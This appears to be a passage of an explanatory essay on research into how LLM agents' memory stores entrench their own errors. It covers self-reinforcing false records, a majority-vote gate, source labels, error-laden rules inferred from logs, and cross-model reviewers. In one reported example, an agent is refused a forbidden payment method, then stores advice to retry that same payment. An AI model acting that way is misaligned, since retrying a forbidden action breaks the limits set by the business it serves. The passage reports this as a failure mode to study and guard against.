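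The ranking can't separate true records from false ones because the question doesn't contain the figure and the records differ by only one digit. In a check of 59 consecutive steps, it returned the same eight records every time. The agent's new answers piled up in the store but never reached the context window, so the agent was in effect rereading an unchanged note. Whether a store started mostly right or mostly wrong, it stayed that way.

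Random drawing therefore exaggerates the danger for an agent whose early records are mostly accurate. Ranking would protect the agent less if its later records matched the question better than the originals did. That could easily happen, since an agent words its answers to fit the questions it gets.

The experiment leaves out other things that would reduce the damage in practice. Its agent can't edit or delete a record, and an agent that could overwrite its mistakes might never approach the limit of 159 false records. The experiment's agent also answers a single question 150 times and never acts on the answer, so there are no late deliveries or complaints that might expose the error.

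### True records added early or late

Chen and colleagues then took stores that began with nine false records in ten and added 15 true records, either at the start of the run, at even intervals or at the end. Each arrangement had 15 runs, across five models and three starting stores. The store ended mostly false in 20% of runs when the true records came early, 33% when they were evenly spaced and 40% when they came late, compared with 47% with none added.

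The arithmetic explains much of this. Adding a true record to $n$ others multiplies the false share by $n/(n+1)$, which lowers it by 9% when the store has ten records and by less than 1% when it has 150. Fifteen true records added at once would cut the false share of the starting store from 90% to 36%, but that of the worst possible final store only from 99% to 91%. True records added early also influence more of the agent's answers, because it has more left to write.

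These percentages stand for 3, 5, 6 and 7 runs out of 15. The last is unreliable, since 79% of runs without added records ended mostly false when there were 44 starting stores instead of three. The order of the percentages held up better. In a larger test with 45 added records and 220 runs per arrangement, the final false share averaged 59% of its maximum when the true records came early, 67% when they were evenly spaced and 77% when they came late. A shop owner who has time for only a few calls to the supplier should make them in the first week.

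### A majority vote, and labels for sources

As a safeguard, the researchers tested a gate that saved a new answer only if it agreed with most of the eight retrieved records. The gate helped or did no harm when one in ten starting records was false, but it made things worse for all five models when nine in ten were false. In a follow-up with three models and seven new starting stores, the average final share of false records was 73%, 75% and 93% without the gate and 99.4% for all three models with it.

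This result follows from the design. If nine of the ten records are false, any eight of them include at least seven false ones. A gate that relies on the majority of the agent's own records can't detect that error, so it never admits the true figure, however often the model gives it.

When nine in ten records were false, labels showing where each record came from lowered the final false share in only two of the five models. They cut one model's rate of copying false records from 80% to 22% but raised another's from 31% to 58%. In all five models, labels that matched which records were true left a smaller share of false records in the store than scrambled or reversed labels did. Accurate origin labels didn't distinguish true records from false ones, because most of the original records were false too. The shop's agent would benefit from a label like "from the supplier's email" only if records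 with that label are right more often than the rest.

In a third test, the researchers replaced one of the eight records with the agent's own previous answer. When most of the records in the store were false, this change left four models performing about the same and made one worse.

### Errors that outlive the rule that caused them

Deleting a mistaken record may not get rid of the error, because the agent may already have acted on it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents* how the error can come back. A mistaken rule shapes what the agent does, the log of that work goes into memory, and the agent later draws a new rule from the log. If the shop's agent deletes its note about the limit, it could infer the same limit again from a year of logs with no day above 100.

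Deleting the first rule leaves the logs and any rules the agent has already drawn from them. This is a logical inference, and Wang and colleagues did not delete rules to see whether they returned. They did trace which rules were in the context window when the agent produced each log. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than other tasks. In most of six comparisons, new rules were more likely to be flagged if a flagged rule had influenced the logs behind them. The largest gap was 55 percentage points. This fits their account, but hard tasks could produce the same pattern. If an agent uses certain rules mostly on hard tasks, those rules will look harmful, and so will any later rules it draws from the same tasks.

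Their main experiment provides stronger evidence. Agents built on three models practised text versions of household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments for ten rounds of 50 tasks. Some agents kept only logs of their work, some kept only the rules they inferred, and some kept both. A fourth group kept the logs, wrote new guidance from them when a task seemed to need it, and discarded that guidance afterwards. The average success rates on new tasks were 53.5% with only logs, 49.0% with only rules, 49.3% with both and 59.9% with temporary guidance.

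A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent discarded its guidance or saved it for later. Discarding it was better in all four settings. On household tasks, a Llama model succeeded 26.7% of the time when it saved its guidance and 54.7% when it discarded it. A stronger Qwen model improved less, from 92.7% to 96.0%.

Mistaken rules can't be the whole reason. In a small test on 30 tasks, Wang and colleagues gave an agent either correct or deliberately wrong instructions. It succeeded on 23% of tasks with no instructions, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones, so it completed only about one fewer task with wrong instructions than with none. In another test, GPT-5.5 screened each new rule before the agent could save it. Screening raised the success rate of an agent that stored only rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers gave the screened rules to an agent that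 normally used temporary guidance, its success rate fell from 56% to 44%. Some stored rules may do harm because they are right for one task but wrong for the next.

### Reviewers who see the evidence

An agent could instead get a second opinion before it saves anything. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) study what happens when an agent makes a mistake, approves of it afterwards and stores it as advice (*Beyond Self-Reflection*). In their example, customers may not pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries this payment, is refused, and concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. It then stores advice to reorder the steps and try the same forbidden payment again.

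Their method, Execute–Distill–Verify, uses three different models. Two of them each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. The third compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. The first two then review each lesson separately, and only lessons that both approve go into memory.

Human annotators checked stored lessons from retail tasks on which at least one attempt had failed. When a single agent reflected on its own attempt, 22% of its lessons endorsed a mistake the agent had made. The share was 11% when one model compared four of its own attempts and 5% with the full method.

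The reviewers' votes can also show whether their mistakes are independent. In a pool of proposed lessons, one reviewer approved 40% of the wrong ones and the other approved 32%. If their errors were independent, both would approve about 13% of the wrong lessons. They both approved 12%, so the second reviewer caught at least as many of the first one's mistakes as an independent reviewer would have. Together, they also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

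The reviewers differ from the majority gate mainly in what they use to check an answer. The gate compares it with records that may all come from the same mistake, while the reviewers look at the attempts, the task's rules and its feedback. Zhu and colleagues warn that the reviewers may still share errors, especially since they also made the attempts. In the shop's case, a reviewer would need the supplier's email, because it couldn't check the agent's note using only the note itself.

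Zhu and colleagues also tested how a wrong lesson affects later tasks. They chose new tasks for which the search returned a lesson the annotators had marked as wrong, and ran them 60 times with each of three versions of memory. The agent repeated the mistake in 50% of runs with the original lesson, 30% with the lesson removed and 20% with it corrected. Presumably the model tends to make the mistake even without the bad advice. Correcting the shop's note to "the limit is not 100 a day, it applies to one product" should therefore protect the shop better than deleting it.

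The memory didn't change while the agent worked on these new tasks, so the experiment measures the harm from one wrong lesson. It doesn't test whether review would keep a growing store free of wrong lessons over 150 steps.

### An illusory truth effect, or a miscount?

An agent could trust a store full of its own answers because of an illusory truth effect or because it double counts the answers as independent reports. Chen and colleagues recorded answers but not confidence, so their data can't directly separate these two faults, though they do rule some things out.

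The stores that began with nine false records provide little evidence about either fault. If each original record is independent and right 80% of the time, nine false records against one true record justify odds of $4^8$, or about 65,000 to 1, in favour of the false figure. An agent that ignored its own answers and relied only on the ten originals would still be wrong at every step. Claude Sonnet 4.5's store ended mostly false in all 20 runs, but the model may have been treating bad evidence as a careful reader would.

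Stores with one false record in ten are more informative, because a careful reader would keep giving the true figure, but half of Gemma's runs went wrong. Neither repetition nor double counting explains how these errors began, since the true figure had more repetitions and more apparent witnesses. A preference for the false figure could explain it. Once Gemma had written that figure several times, repetition or double counting could have strengthened the error, but the preference alone might have been enough.

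Labels could let an agent discount its own answers, but the researchers tested them on mostly false stores, where doing so would still leave nine false original records and one true one. The labels' failure there doesn't show that the models ignored where the records came from.

This evidence can be explained without an illusory truth effect. The prompt presents the records as information for answering a question, and in the main version it doesn't identify which ones the model wrote. It is reasonable for the model to treat them as evidence. The mistake is saving each answer as if it were a new observation.

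A direct test could give the agent two records from equally reliable sources, one with the true figure and one with a false figure, plus 20 answers it gave after reading them, all favouring the false figure. The agent would state how likely the false figure is to be correct. In half of the trials, the prompt would explain that the 20 answers were the agent's own and rested only on the two records. If this explanation returned its confidence to the level it had with the two records alone, the agent had been treating its own answers as independent reports. If its confidence stayed higher even though it could correctly say where the answers came from, repetition itself would be the more likely cause.
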